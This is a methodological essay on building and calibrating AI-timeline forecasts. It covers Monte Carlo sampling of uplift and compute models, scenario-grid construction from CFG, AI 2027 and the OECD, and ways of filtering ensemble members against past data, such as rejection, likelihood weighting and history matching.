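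With a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at AC, AC arrives in spring 2030 if the present uplift is 1.04x, in May 2029 if it is 1.2x, and in September 2027 if it is 4x. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. He also considered a private estimate of 1.7x by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covered AI research labour as a whole, and chose a median of 2x. METR's eight-parameter model assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. Its formula, uplift = 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share, converts that range to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

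One way to turn the conflicting evidence into a range is to give (uplift − 1) a lognormal distribution, with METR's upper figure as the 10th percentile and Anthropic's as the 90th. The median uplift is then 1.77x, close to what Greenblatt and Kokotajlo believed. This isn't independent support, because Kokotajlo started from the same two sources.

The doubling time comes from comparing two surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25x in the first and 4x seven months later. That is 3.6 doublings of (uplift − 1), or one about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo's median is longer still, at 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, so his estimate is not independent of Lifland's.

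Overestimation biases the doubling time less than it biases the level. If staff always report three times their true gain, the ratio between two surveys is still correct. A worse problem is that the earlier figure was a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. If a comparable earlier figure were 1.5x, the uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two.

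### Parameters that move together

Suppose a forecaster trusts the figure of 1.25x and dates it to September 2025. An uplift of 4x in August 2026 then implies a doubling time of 3.1 months, because (uplift − 1) has grown twelvefold in eleven months. An uplift of 1.5x implies a doubling time of 11 months. The three-parameter model gives these waits until AC:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time 3.1 months | Doubling time 11 months |
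|---|---|---|
| 4x | 8 months | 29 months |
| 1.5x | 16 months | 58 months |

Only the waits of 8 and 58 months are consistent with the starting figure. If the computer draws the two parameters independently, half of the members have a history that contradicts what the forecaster believes. Those members also fall in the middle of the range, so the spread looks narrower than it should.

Drawing parameters independently can also produce impossible ensemble members. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses two linked quantities. The first is the effective compute needed to train AGI, defined as AI that could readily do essentially all cognitive tasks. The second is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of those tasks and AGI. AI in 2023 could do far less than 20%, so if AGI needed three orders of magnitude more effective compute than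 the largest training run at the time, the gap had to be smaller than three orders of magnitude.

Davidson's best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, but the median in his sample was only about 3.3, because low requirements are incompatible with large gaps. As a result, the median time between 20% and full automation was about four years, compared with about five in the run with best-guess inputs. It fell to about three when he allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

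When two parameters have no strict limit but tend to rise together, the forecaster can set a correlation ρ. The computer draws two independent values, z₁ and z₂, from a standard bell curve. It uses z₁ for the first parameter and

ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂

for the second, then converts both to the chosen distributions. The AI Futures Model links the parameters for how quickly AI gets better at coding with those for how quickly its research taste improves, and this affects the results a lot. In the December 2025 version with Lifland's parameters, 17% of all runs had a taste feedback at least as strong as the one in *AI 2027*. Among runs that reached the superhuman coder in 2027, it was 35%. The correlation is itself a judgement, and Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival should go with fast progress afterwards. If AC comes late, he pointed out, developers will have accumulated vast amounts of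 compute by then.

Sometimes the simplest way to link two parameters is to draw different quantities and calculate the parameters from them. METR needed separate exponents for the returns to labour and the returns to compute, so it drew their sum and labour's share of the sum. Calculating the exponents from those linked them without the need to specify a correlation.

Forethought had a similar choice. Its r equals p/β, where p measures how much extra parallel research labour speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It drew p and r independently and calculated β from them. Although β is more fundamental than r, the best evidence is about r, and it comes from comparing growth in research input with growth in efficiency. Drawing p and β separately would produce values of r that conflict with that evidence. The general rule is to independently draw the quantities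 that have separate evidence.

### Ten thousand runs of Davidson's model

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a Monte Carlo analysis of Davidson's model with 10,000 draws. The median requirement for AGI was about 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. In 89% of runs, AI could automate the whole economy before 2100. The main percentiles, with Davidson's own beliefs alongside, were:

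| Percentile | Sampled arrival of AGI | Sampled years from 20% to 100% automation | Davidson's belief about those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | early 2029 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50th | early 2043 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 20 |

The last column shows the sampled results after Davidson adjusted them by eye. He did this mainly because the model leaves out some sudden jumps in capability and the delays in training and deploying AI. He widened the range at both ends and barely changed the median.

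The 1st percentile for AGI's arrival was early 2025, so about 1% of the runs had AGI arriving by a date that has since passed without it. Anyone reusing the sample would first remove those runs.

The 11% of runs that don't reach full automation by 2100 belong in the count for arrival dates, which is why the 90th percentile is "2100 or later". If a forecaster drops them, the median covers only the runs that succeed and is earlier. Epoch AI did this in the Direct approach model until January 2024. A forecaster does have to drop them when calculating the years between 20% and 100% automation, because they have no date for 100%. The sampled years in the table therefore apply only if full automation arrives this century.

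### How many runs a tail needs

If a share p of all possible runs has some feature, the share in a sample of N runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

With 10,000 runs and a true share of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, so the sample share will usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. That is precise enough for Davidson's 1st percentile. To keep the standard error at a tenth of the share itself, a forecaster needs about 900 runs for a share of 10%, 9,900 for 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%. A useful rule of thumb is therefore to have about a hundred runs with the feature.

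If none of N runs has a given feature, the true share of runs with it could still be as high as about 3/N, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. METR plotted 40 trajectories, which is enough to show the general shape, but the earliest tenth contains only four. A forecaster who plans to discard runs later should start with many more, because a filter that keeps one run in a hundred leaves only 100 out of 10,000.

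If the tail of the distribution comes from an error, more runs will only reproduce that error more precisely. In August 2023, Epoch AI fixed a bug in the Direct approach model that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of simulations. The same day, it fixed another bug that sometimes made two consecutive simulations with the same settings give identical results, because of how the program seeded its random number generator. Reading the parameter values of a few of the most extreme members is a quick way to check the tail for errors.

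### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input changes. METR fixed one parameter at a time, drew the others from their distributions, and recorded the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. Two parameters delayed that date far more than the rest: the rate at which software improvements get harder to find, and the amount of extra effective compute AI needs to automate more tasks. Labour's share of research had little effect, because automation raises the supply of labour while the supply of compute also grows quickly.

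How much an input matters depends on its range as well as on the equation. In the three-parameter uplift model, changing the doubling time from 3.5 to 7 months delays AC by 15 months, and changing present uplift from 4x to 1.2x delays it by more than 19. Present uplift matters more, even though a logarithm dampens its effect, because the evidence about it is divided enough to support a wide range. A better uplift study would therefore narrow this forecast more than a better estimate of the doubling time.

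Epoch AI also ran Davidson's model with a more aggressive distribution for the compute requirement, with a median of 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. This moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2033. A critic of that forecast should therefore examine the compute requirement first.

Testing one parameter at a time can miss the effects of combinations. METR found that setting the difficulty of finding improvements to 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, moved the median only to 2034, and concluded that a date after 2036 would require both high difficulty and slow automation. A forecaster can find such combinations without further simulation by checking which parameter values are shared by the tenth of runs with the latest dates.

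### From model output to published forecast

Three people used the same model to make the August 2026 forecasts for AC. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles range from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to October 2070 for Lifland.

Those are adjusted forecasts, and the AI Futures Project explains how each author changed the sampled output by hand:

- Kokotajlo's shift of one month implies a sampled median of about December 2027. In December 2025 he had moved everything a year later instead.
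- Halstead's output gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The cut of about ten percentage points moved his 90th percentile from around 2035 to 2050.
- Lifland made his forecast longer to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for the possibility that a shortage of training data slows progress.

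The length of the later tails therefore depends in large part on how much each author distrusts the model. Lifland has some reason for caution. He forecast a superhuman coder for 2030 when the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028, and he now thinks his own date looks more accurate. But he is judging his own forecast, and no superhuman coder exists yet to test either date.

Halstead made his adjustments inside the sample when forecasting the time from AC to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, which would shorten the longest waits, so he gave each run a maximum length drawn from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays that the model doesn't represent. He then reweighted the runs to match his adjusted dates for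 AC. These numbers are guesses too, but anyone who disagrees with the ten-year cap can change it and run the sample again.

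## Writing scenarios and choosing which ones to publish

Scenario writers choose the members of their ensembles by hand, and have to reduce hundreds of possible futures to a few that people will read. They can lay out a grid of possibilities and narrow it down, or write forward from the present.

### A grid of 512 futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a grid for a project that ran from August 2024 to April 2025. Its staff first collected factors that could change a major policy or investment decision. They reported 25, although their published list has 22. They then kept the factors that were most independent of one another. They cut upstream factors, such as a shortage of training data, which matter mainly through their effect on other factors. They also cut downstream ones, such as job losses, which mostly follow from how capable AI becomes. Nine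 yes-or-no questions remained:

- Can AI agents reliably do well-defined office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI speed up AI research and development at least threefold?
- Do guardrails on closed AI systems prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to keep AI systems on their developers' goals once people can no longer judge the systems' work accurately (scalable alignment)?
- Is the leading US developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
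- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can anyone download the weights of an AI trained with more than 10^27 operations?
- Have the US and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to decisive AI power?
- Do at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful AI?

Nine such questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers. Listing every combination and then removing the bad ones is called morphological analysis.

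### Removing combinations that don't fit together

Three of CFG's questions are enough to show how the check works:

| AI speeds up AI research threefold | US–China race | Binding agreement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keep |
| No | No | Yes | Keep |
| No | Yes | No | Discard |
| No | Yes | Yes | Discard |
| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
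| Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the dates |

The two discarded rows break CFG's rule that there is no race without automated research. Checking pairs of answers saves work because the full grid has 144 pairs, compared with 512 combinations, and rejecting one pair removes all 128 combinations that contain it.

The last row combines a race with an agreement to restrict AI. Both could happen in the same scenario if, for example, two governments started a race in 2027 and signed an agreement in 2029. The row is impossible only if all the answers describe the same moment, so a builder has to decide whether they do before starting the check.

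CFG discarded combinations for being inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and only inconsistency is a matter of logic. The rule about the race rests on the staff's opinion that AI wouldn't become a national security priority without the gains from automated research. But governments could spend heavily before those gains arrive because they expect them.

The rule that looks most like a matter of logic is CFG's exclusion of scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead over China, unless there is a multilateral agreement. An American front-runner would be at least a year ahead of its Chinese rivals, so the US lead couldn't be narrow. But a Chinese front-runner satisfies both definitions, and CFG gives no reason for excluding that case.

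The other two rules would cause problems for anyone who coded them. CFG wanted to exclude futures with powerful open-weight AI (AI whose weights anyone can download) but no large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. But the pair it listed for removal is powerful open-weight AI with inadequate guardrails, which is the case it wanted to keep. A program that followed the list would delete the wrong 128 combinations. The correct rule would also delete 128, so counting the remaining combinations would not reveal the mistake.

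CFG also discarded futures with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, reasoning that alignment matters less when AI is weaker. Taken literally, this means that every remaining future without automated research has scalable alignment. When the answer to a question makes no difference to a scenario, it is better to merge the two versions than to delete one.

Together, these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG's staff grouped these into about ten narratives by asking whether a different answer would change the decisions policymakers face. The grouping reduced the set by a much larger factor than the consistency rules did, and it depended entirely on judgement.

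The UK government followed similar steps in 2023. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations, of which 13 passed the consistency check. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five they thought most likely.

### Events that overtook the drafts

CFG sent its first draft to outside experts in September 2024 and collected comments until April 2025. None of the 20 experts came directly from industry. One of the original candidate parameters was the result of the US presidential election, which was settled in November when Donald Trump won. CFG revised the scenarios after the election, and again after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight systems. Because of the Chinese releases, CFG wrote a new ending for the fastest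 scenario, in which AI development is spread across more companies and countries. CFG acknowledged that it had added the latest events without another round of structured expert feedback.

The experts changed the stories too. CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of them thought a long standoff was plausible, so CFG wrote both endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents five scenarios, each with two endings. One arms-race ending includes an invasion of Taiwan, although CFG had cut a Taiwan crisis from the grid as an upstream factor.

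### Writing AI 2027 forwards

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) started from the present instead. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

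Writing forwards means finding a cause for each event, which can show authors that a future is harder to reach than they thought. After finishing the ending in which the race continues, the team wanted a hopeful one from roughly the same premises. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to have the world slow down long enough to solve a difficult alignment problem, but they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. In the published version, a delay of a few months happens to be enough. They included a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident.

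A story written this way is hard to move to a different year. Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication it was 2028. The team could easily have adjusted the compute figures, but moving the whole story a year later would have taken a lot of work. Astral Codex Ten said the team kept the date because 2027 was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and because changing it would have been annoying.

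### The most likely year and the median year

The most likely year is the mode of a forecast. The median is the date by which there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. These invented probabilities for the arrival of AGI show how far apart the two can be:

| Arrival of AGI | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 16% | 46% |
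| 2029 | 12% | 58% |
| 2030 | 9% | 67% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 18% | 85% |
| After 2035, or never | 15% | 100% |

The most likely year for AGI, the mode, is 2027, but there is a 70% chance that it arrives later, and the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until 2029. The distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail on the right, because AGI can't arrive before the forecast begins but can arrive decades later.

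A scenario set in the modal year is therefore a fast one. Alexander described *AI 2027* at its launch as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four out of five outcomes would be slower. The mode also changes less with new evidence. If the forecaster in the table shifts ten percentage points of probability from 2028 to the years after 2030, the median moves to early 2030 and the mode stays at 2027.

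### Choosing the likeliest next step

An author who writes forwards and picks the most likely event at every step can miss the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company keeps its best AI secret and a 40% chance that it releases the AI. If the company keeps the AI secret, one of three equally likely government reactions follows. If it releases the AI, there is a 90% chance that rivals copy it. An author who picks the most likely first step chooses secrecy, and each story that follows has a probability of 60% × 1/3, or 20%. The story in which the company releases the AI and rivals copy it has a probability of 40% × 90%, or 36%.

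Even the most likely complete story can be unusual. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, and over three years, the story in which it never happens is more likely than any other specific sequence. But that story has a probability of only about 33%, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the event happens at least once. Lifland called the step-by-step method "a bit degenerate" for this reason, and thought *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises. He also noted that each surprise gives critics a specific, unlikely event to attack.

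The team partly solved this problem by first choosing the most likely answer to each big question, such as whether the AIs become misaligned, and then filling in the details.

Similarly, adding up the most likely time for each step can underestimate how long a scenario will take on average. Suppose a scenario has four steps, each of which most often takes three months but takes six on average because some delays are very long. The most likely times add up to one year, but the average total is two years.

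### How readers took the title

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project objected to coverage in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it rejected the suggestion that its authors had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027, and complained that some articles had compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but measuring from the old mode of 2027 makes the delay look about a year longer. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used Lifland's parameters, then the default on the project's website. The project contacted each publication, and the only one that replied denied any error.

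The record supports the authors' account of the numbers. In his launch article, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median was later than the story's date. But the scenario's title gave a single year, and its introduction called the story the authors' "best guess". The authors conceded that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and they didn't add an explanation to the introduction until November 2025. Printing the mode and the median next to the title would have prevented much of the confusion.

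### Four growth rates from the OECD

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. They used expert interviews and standard foresight methods, and then extended past trends to make each story concrete. For software they started from METR's finding that the 50% time horizon doubles about every seven months. Applied for five years, their rules give very different results:

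| Scenario | Rule | Growth in time horizon over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at double the present length | 2x |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | about 29x |
| Progress continues | Every doubling takes seven months | about 380x |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | about 360,000x |

The last two scenarios differ by a factor of almost 1,000, even though the four names sound like evenly spaced steps. Hobbs and colleagues called the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. They calculated that AI would reach the level of the accelerating scenario in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if it took 3% less.

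They assigned no probabilities to the four scenarios and concluded that the evidence couldn't rule any of them out. But in their case against a stall, they wrote that some further algorithmic advances were likely by 2030.

In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI in 2030 completes software tasks of about four hours, a level it has already passed. GPT-5 had reached 3.6 hours before the scenarios' cut-off in October 2025, and the Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published the scenarios. Progress could still stall, but for software it would have to stall at a higher level than the scenario describes.

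### What selection does to the range

Authors choose scenarios for reasons other than probability. The think tank Centre for Future Generations says it wanted the scenarios in *The future of AI* to be diverse and thought-provoking starting points as well as plausible ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that planners focus on futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has prepared for. It compares this with planning for a major terrorist attack, which is worth doing even if the chance of one is low.

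These are sensible ways to choose scenarios for testing a policy, but they mean that counting scenarios doesn't give probabilities. Suppose that 70 out of 100 equally likely futures are much alike and the other 30 are very different from one another. An author who wants five diverse stories might take one from the 70 and four from the 30. The story from the 70 then represents 70% of the probability but is only 20% of the set. For the same reason, evidence that rules out one of the five stories doesn't necessarily remove 20% of the probability.

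The ends of the range also depend on the authors' judgement. In CFG's five scenarios, the compute used for the largest training run initially grows by 2.5x to 3.5x a year. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier AI has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, so even CFG's fastest scenario has slower growth than the past trend. CFG expects limits on electricity, chips and data to slow the growth. That may be right, but the range follows from this expectation, so it can't be evidence for it.

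None of the UK scenarios matches the OECD scenario in which progress stalls, since even at their lowest level of capability, AI in 2030 is substantially better than it was in 2026. They also assume no intervention by the UK government, because officials want to use them to test possible interventions. Their range is therefore not a confidence interval for what will actually happen, which would have to include the government's response.

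The Government Office for Science left the likelihood of its scenarios out of scope, and it couldn't have just added percentages afterwards, because the scenarios overlap and the real future could combine parts of several or move from one to another. A team that wants probabilities has to start with categories that cover every outcome without overlapping, such as ranges for the time horizon at the end of 2030. It can then estimate a probability for each range and write a story set inside it, but the probability applies to the whole range rather than to the story.

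## Checking members against past data and deciding which to keep

A forecaster can run a hindcast for every member of an ensemble, as titotal did for the *AI 2027* timelines model, but needs a rule to decide which of thousands of members to keep. The simplest rule uses only the fact that some milestone hasn't arrived yet. Three other rules compare each member's output with a measured value and differ in how they allow for errors in the measurement and in the model.

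### Dropping members whose date has passed

If a member has AC arriving in March 2026 and no company had an AC by then, the member is wrong and the forecaster can drop it. Suppose this removes p percent of the members. The survivors run from the old p-th percentile to the 100th, so the middle one is halfway between:

new median = old (50 + p/2)th percentile

By the same reasoning, the new 10th percentile is the old (10 + 0.9p)th, and the new 90th is the old (90 + 0.1p)th. In Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, the 10th percentile for AC was January 2027. If that month passes without an AC and he changes nothing else, his new median will be the old 55th percentile. His new 10th percentile will be the old 19th and his new 90th the old 91st, so the early end of the range moves by 9 percentile points of the old distribution and the late end by only 1.

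Medians therefore drift later even when nothing surprising happens. In the invented AGI forecast used earlier to distinguish the mode from the median, 30% of the probability falls before 2028. If 2027 ends without AGI, which the forecaster thought 70% likely, the median moves from 2029 to late 2030. Anyone comparing an old median with a new one should first work out how much of the change comes from time passing without the event.

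Dropping members whose predicted AGI date has already passed changes the median little when there are few of them. In Davidson's model they are 1% of runs, and dropping them moves the median to the old 50.5th percentile, which is only a few months later.

The rule also needs a milestone that outsiders can observe. A company could have an AC for months before anyone else knew, so a forecaster should wait a while after the date a member predicts before dropping that member.

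A bigger weakness is that the rule doesn't use most of the evidence. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours.

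A record can't fall unless someone corrects the measurement, so the forecaster can drop every December outcome below 12 hours. With a lognormal distribution fitted to the three percentiles, this cutoff removes about 12% of the probability and moves the median only from 24 to 26 hours. But reaching 12 hours so early in the year is much stronger evidence than this small shift reflects. A trajectory that reaches 12 hours in September and 16 in December is already wrong, but the cutoff keeps it because its December value is still possible. To remove it, the forecaster has to compare the whole path with the data.

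### Cotra's discount for compute already reached

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) removed low estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI, for much the same reason that others remove early dates. Some of her anchors gave a real chance that companies could already afford enough compute. She thought this unlikely because some company would then probably have trained a transformative system, or at least one with a massive economic impact. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AI, took about 10^23 operations to train and cost around $1 million, and companies would have spent much more if they had expected large profits.

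This argument gets weaker as the compute gets more expensive, so Cotra used a sliding scale instead of a single cut-off:

- Below 10^23 operations, she removed practically all the probability.
- Above 10^27, she removed none.
- In between, the share she kept rose in a straight line with the exponent, which gives a quarter at 10^24, half at 10^25 and three quarters at 10^26.

She then rescaled each anchor's distribution so that its probabilities added up to 100% again. The discount removed about 30% of the distribution for the lifetime anchor, which is based on a person growing up. It removed about 10% from one of the neural network anchors and less than 5% from each of the others.

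Rescaling hides some of the evidence about which anchors did better. An anchor with 30% of its probability on requirements that now look wrong did worse than one with none there, but the two look equally good after rescaling. Cotra therefore treated the anchors that lost probability as less credible. The exact correction is to multiply each anchor's weight by the share of its probability that remains. If two anchors start with equal weights and one loses 30% while the other loses nothing, the new weights are 0.7/1.7 and 1/1.7, or about 41% and 59%. Filtering all the members in one pool makes this correction automatically, but a forecaster who filters each structure separately and then mixes them has to make it by hand.

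Cotra set her final weights by judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor 5%, citing the discount and AI systems' need for many more examples than people. She described the discount as almost a factor of two against that anchor, but a 30% loss is a factor of about 1.4.

Her forecast still turned out too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year, compared with about 200% in later data. She had relied mostly on a study of six image-recognition systems, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones. Removing low compute requirements couldn't correct this error, because every remaining member used the same slow rate.

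### Rejecting members outside a tolerance

Rejection compares a number from each member with an observation. The forecaster keeps a member if

|output − observation| ≤ tolerance

and gives all the survivors equal weight. Lifland and colleagues filtered the AI Futures Model in much this way in November 2026.

The uplift formula, which comes from the August update by Lifland and colleagues, is small enough to show what rejection does. Take three invented values for each parameter:

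- present uplift u: 1.5, 2 or 3
- doubling time D: 3.5, 5 or 8 months
- uplift at AC, U: 10, 20 or 40

Taking every combination of these gives 27 members. The formula, D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)), puts AC between 7.6 and 50.3 months away, with a median of 21.2 months.

Running the same formula backwards gives the uplift each member had 12 months ago:

past uplift = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(−12/D)

| Present uplift | Doubling time 3.5 months | 5 months | 8 months |
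|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.71 |

Suppose a survey from 12 months ago put uplift at 1.2, and the forecaster chooses a tolerance of 0.1. Only the three cells on the diagonal from bottom left to top right are between 1.1 and 1.3. Each cell stands for three members with different values of U, so nine members pass.

The check removes two thirds of the ensemble, but the remaining members' forecast times to AC still range from 7.6 to 50.3 months, and the median is still 21.2. A member with high uplift now and fast doubling had the same uplift a year ago as one with low uplift now and slow doubling, so checking the past value doesn't separate them. But high present uplift and fast doubling both bring AC closer in the forecast, so the remaining members include the earliest and latest of the original ensemble.

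If the forecaster adds a second observation, that present uplift is between 1.7 and 2.3, three members survive, with AC 15.8, 21.2 and 26.4 months away. All three have u = 2 and D = 5 and differ only in U. U doesn't appear in the formula for past uplift, so more data on past uplift won't narrow this range unless the forecaster linked U to another parameter when drawing the sample. Otherwise, narrowing it requires evidence about how much uplift an AC would provide.

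The choice of tolerance can matter as much as the data. Lowering the first cut-off from 1.1 to 1.09 lets in the two cells that narrowly missed, so 15 members pass the first test instead of nine. Raising the upper limit instead also has a reasonable justification. The quantity that doubles is (uplift − 1), and a range of 0.1 to 0.3 allows it to be half the observed 0.2 but only one and a half times as large. Allowing a factor of two in both directions gives an upper limit of 1.4. With the condition on present uplift still in place, the results are:

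| Past uplift accepted | Members kept | Median wait for AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 3 | 21.2 months |
| 1.09 to 1.3 | 6 | 17.2 months |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | 6 | 25.9 months |

The median moves by almost nine months between the last two rows, although the observation is the same. An ensemble of 27 members on a coarse grid exaggerates this sensitivity. With thousands of random draws, moving a limit by 0.01 would usually add only a few members, but the difference between upper limits of 1.3 and 1.4 would remain. A forecaster should therefore settle the tolerance and its scale before looking at the dates, then publish the result for at least one other tolerance as well.

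### Weighting members by how well they fit

Rejection treats a past uplift of 1.11 as perfect and one of 1.09 as worthless. Likelihood weights avoid this by keeping every member and giving the poor fits less influence. A member's likelihood is the probability of getting the observation if that member were right. If errors in the observation follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the weight is

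w = exp(−½ × ((output − observation)/σ)²)

A member that matches exactly gets a weight of 1, one that misses by one standard deviation gets 0.61, and one that misses by three gets 0.01. When there are several observations with independent errors, the forecaster multiplies each member's weights together. Given the priors and the model, the probability of reaching AC before 2028 is the share of the total weight held by members that do so.

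In the example, suppose the observed past uplift is again 1.2, with σ = 0.05. The cells on the diagonal get weights between 0.90 and 0.98. The two cells at 1.09 get about 0.1 each, so they contribute a little instead of being fully kept or dropped. The weighted median is still 21.2 months.

The cost is that most of the weight can end up on a few members, and an ensemble that looks large may then behave like a small one. The effective sample size measures this:

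effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If every member has the same weight, the effective sample size equals the number of members. If 10 members out of 1,000 have a weight of 1 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.01, it is about 39. In the 27-member example it is about 10, close to the nine members that survived rejection. Adding a second observation, a present uplift of 2 with σ = 0.3, lowers it to about 5.

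A forecaster who wants percentiles should apply the earlier rule of thumb, about a hundred runs for any tail worth reporting, to the effective sample size rather than the number of runs. If the effective sample size is too low, the forecaster should draw more members. Increasing σ would also raise it, but would change the forecast by treating the data as less accurate than the forecaster believes they are.

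Choosing σ takes as much judgement as choosing a tolerance. If σ were 0.1 in the example instead of 0.05, the effective sample size would be 19 and the observation would rule out much less. But σ has the advantage of a meaning outside the model, so someone who knows the survey can argue about whether 0.05 is right.

### History matching

Likelihood weights as defined above assume that the only reason a correct member could miss is an error in the observation. But even the best parameter values may miss, because the equations are a simplification. History matching, a method used for large scientific simulations, includes that error explicitly. For each member, the forecaster calculates an implausibility:

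I = |observation − output| / √(observation variance + model-error variance)

The first variance describes how far the measurement may be from the truth, and the second describes how far the model may be from the truth even with its best parameters. A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The forecaster rejects a member if I is greater than about 3.

*Constraints on galaxy formation models from the galaxy stellar mass function* (2016) explains the cutoff of 3 using a theorem by the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim. Any continuous distribution with a single peak, even a lopsided one, has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean. A correct member therefore has at most a 5% chance of failing the test on one observation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance is only about 0.3%.

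That paper adds a third variance to the formula to cover the error of an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of a simulation. Researchers use an emulator when a galaxy simulation is too slow to run for every set of parameters. They run the simulation for some sets and fit the emulator to the results. A forecaster whose forecasting formula takes a fraction of a second to compute can run every member and leave this variance out.

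In the 27-member example, suppose the survey error has a standard deviation of 0.05. With no model error, the test keeps members whose past uplift is within 0.15 of 1.2, which are the same 15 that the 1.09 cut-off keeps. If the model error also has a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit rises to 0.21 and the test keeps 24 members, rejecting only the three with a past uplift of 1.71. Someone who doesn't trust the equations very much has to allow for a larger model error, and so can't use the test to reject many members.

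The model error is the hardest number to choose. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026) suggests basing it on knowledge of the field or on a set of pilot runs. For AI forecasts, a reasonable minimum is the gap between the predictions of two model structures that both seem plausible. The gap between the exponential and superexponential time horizon curves compared earlier widens quickly, so the model error allowed should grow with the length of the hindcast.

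With several observations, the usual rule is to judge a member by its largest implausibility, so it has to pass every test. The more tests there are, the more likely this rule is to reject a correct member. If a correct member has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation* (2010) also considered more cautious measures that don't reject a model because of a single data point.

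History matching is good at finding members that are clearly wrong, but it doesn't rank the rest. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) points out that a member can survive because it fits well or because the uncertainties are large. A member with an implausibility of 2.9 counts as much as one with 0.1. The survivors are called "not ruled out yet". The surviving region of parameter values has no probability attached, so it isn't a 95% interval, even though the cut-off comes from a 95% rule.

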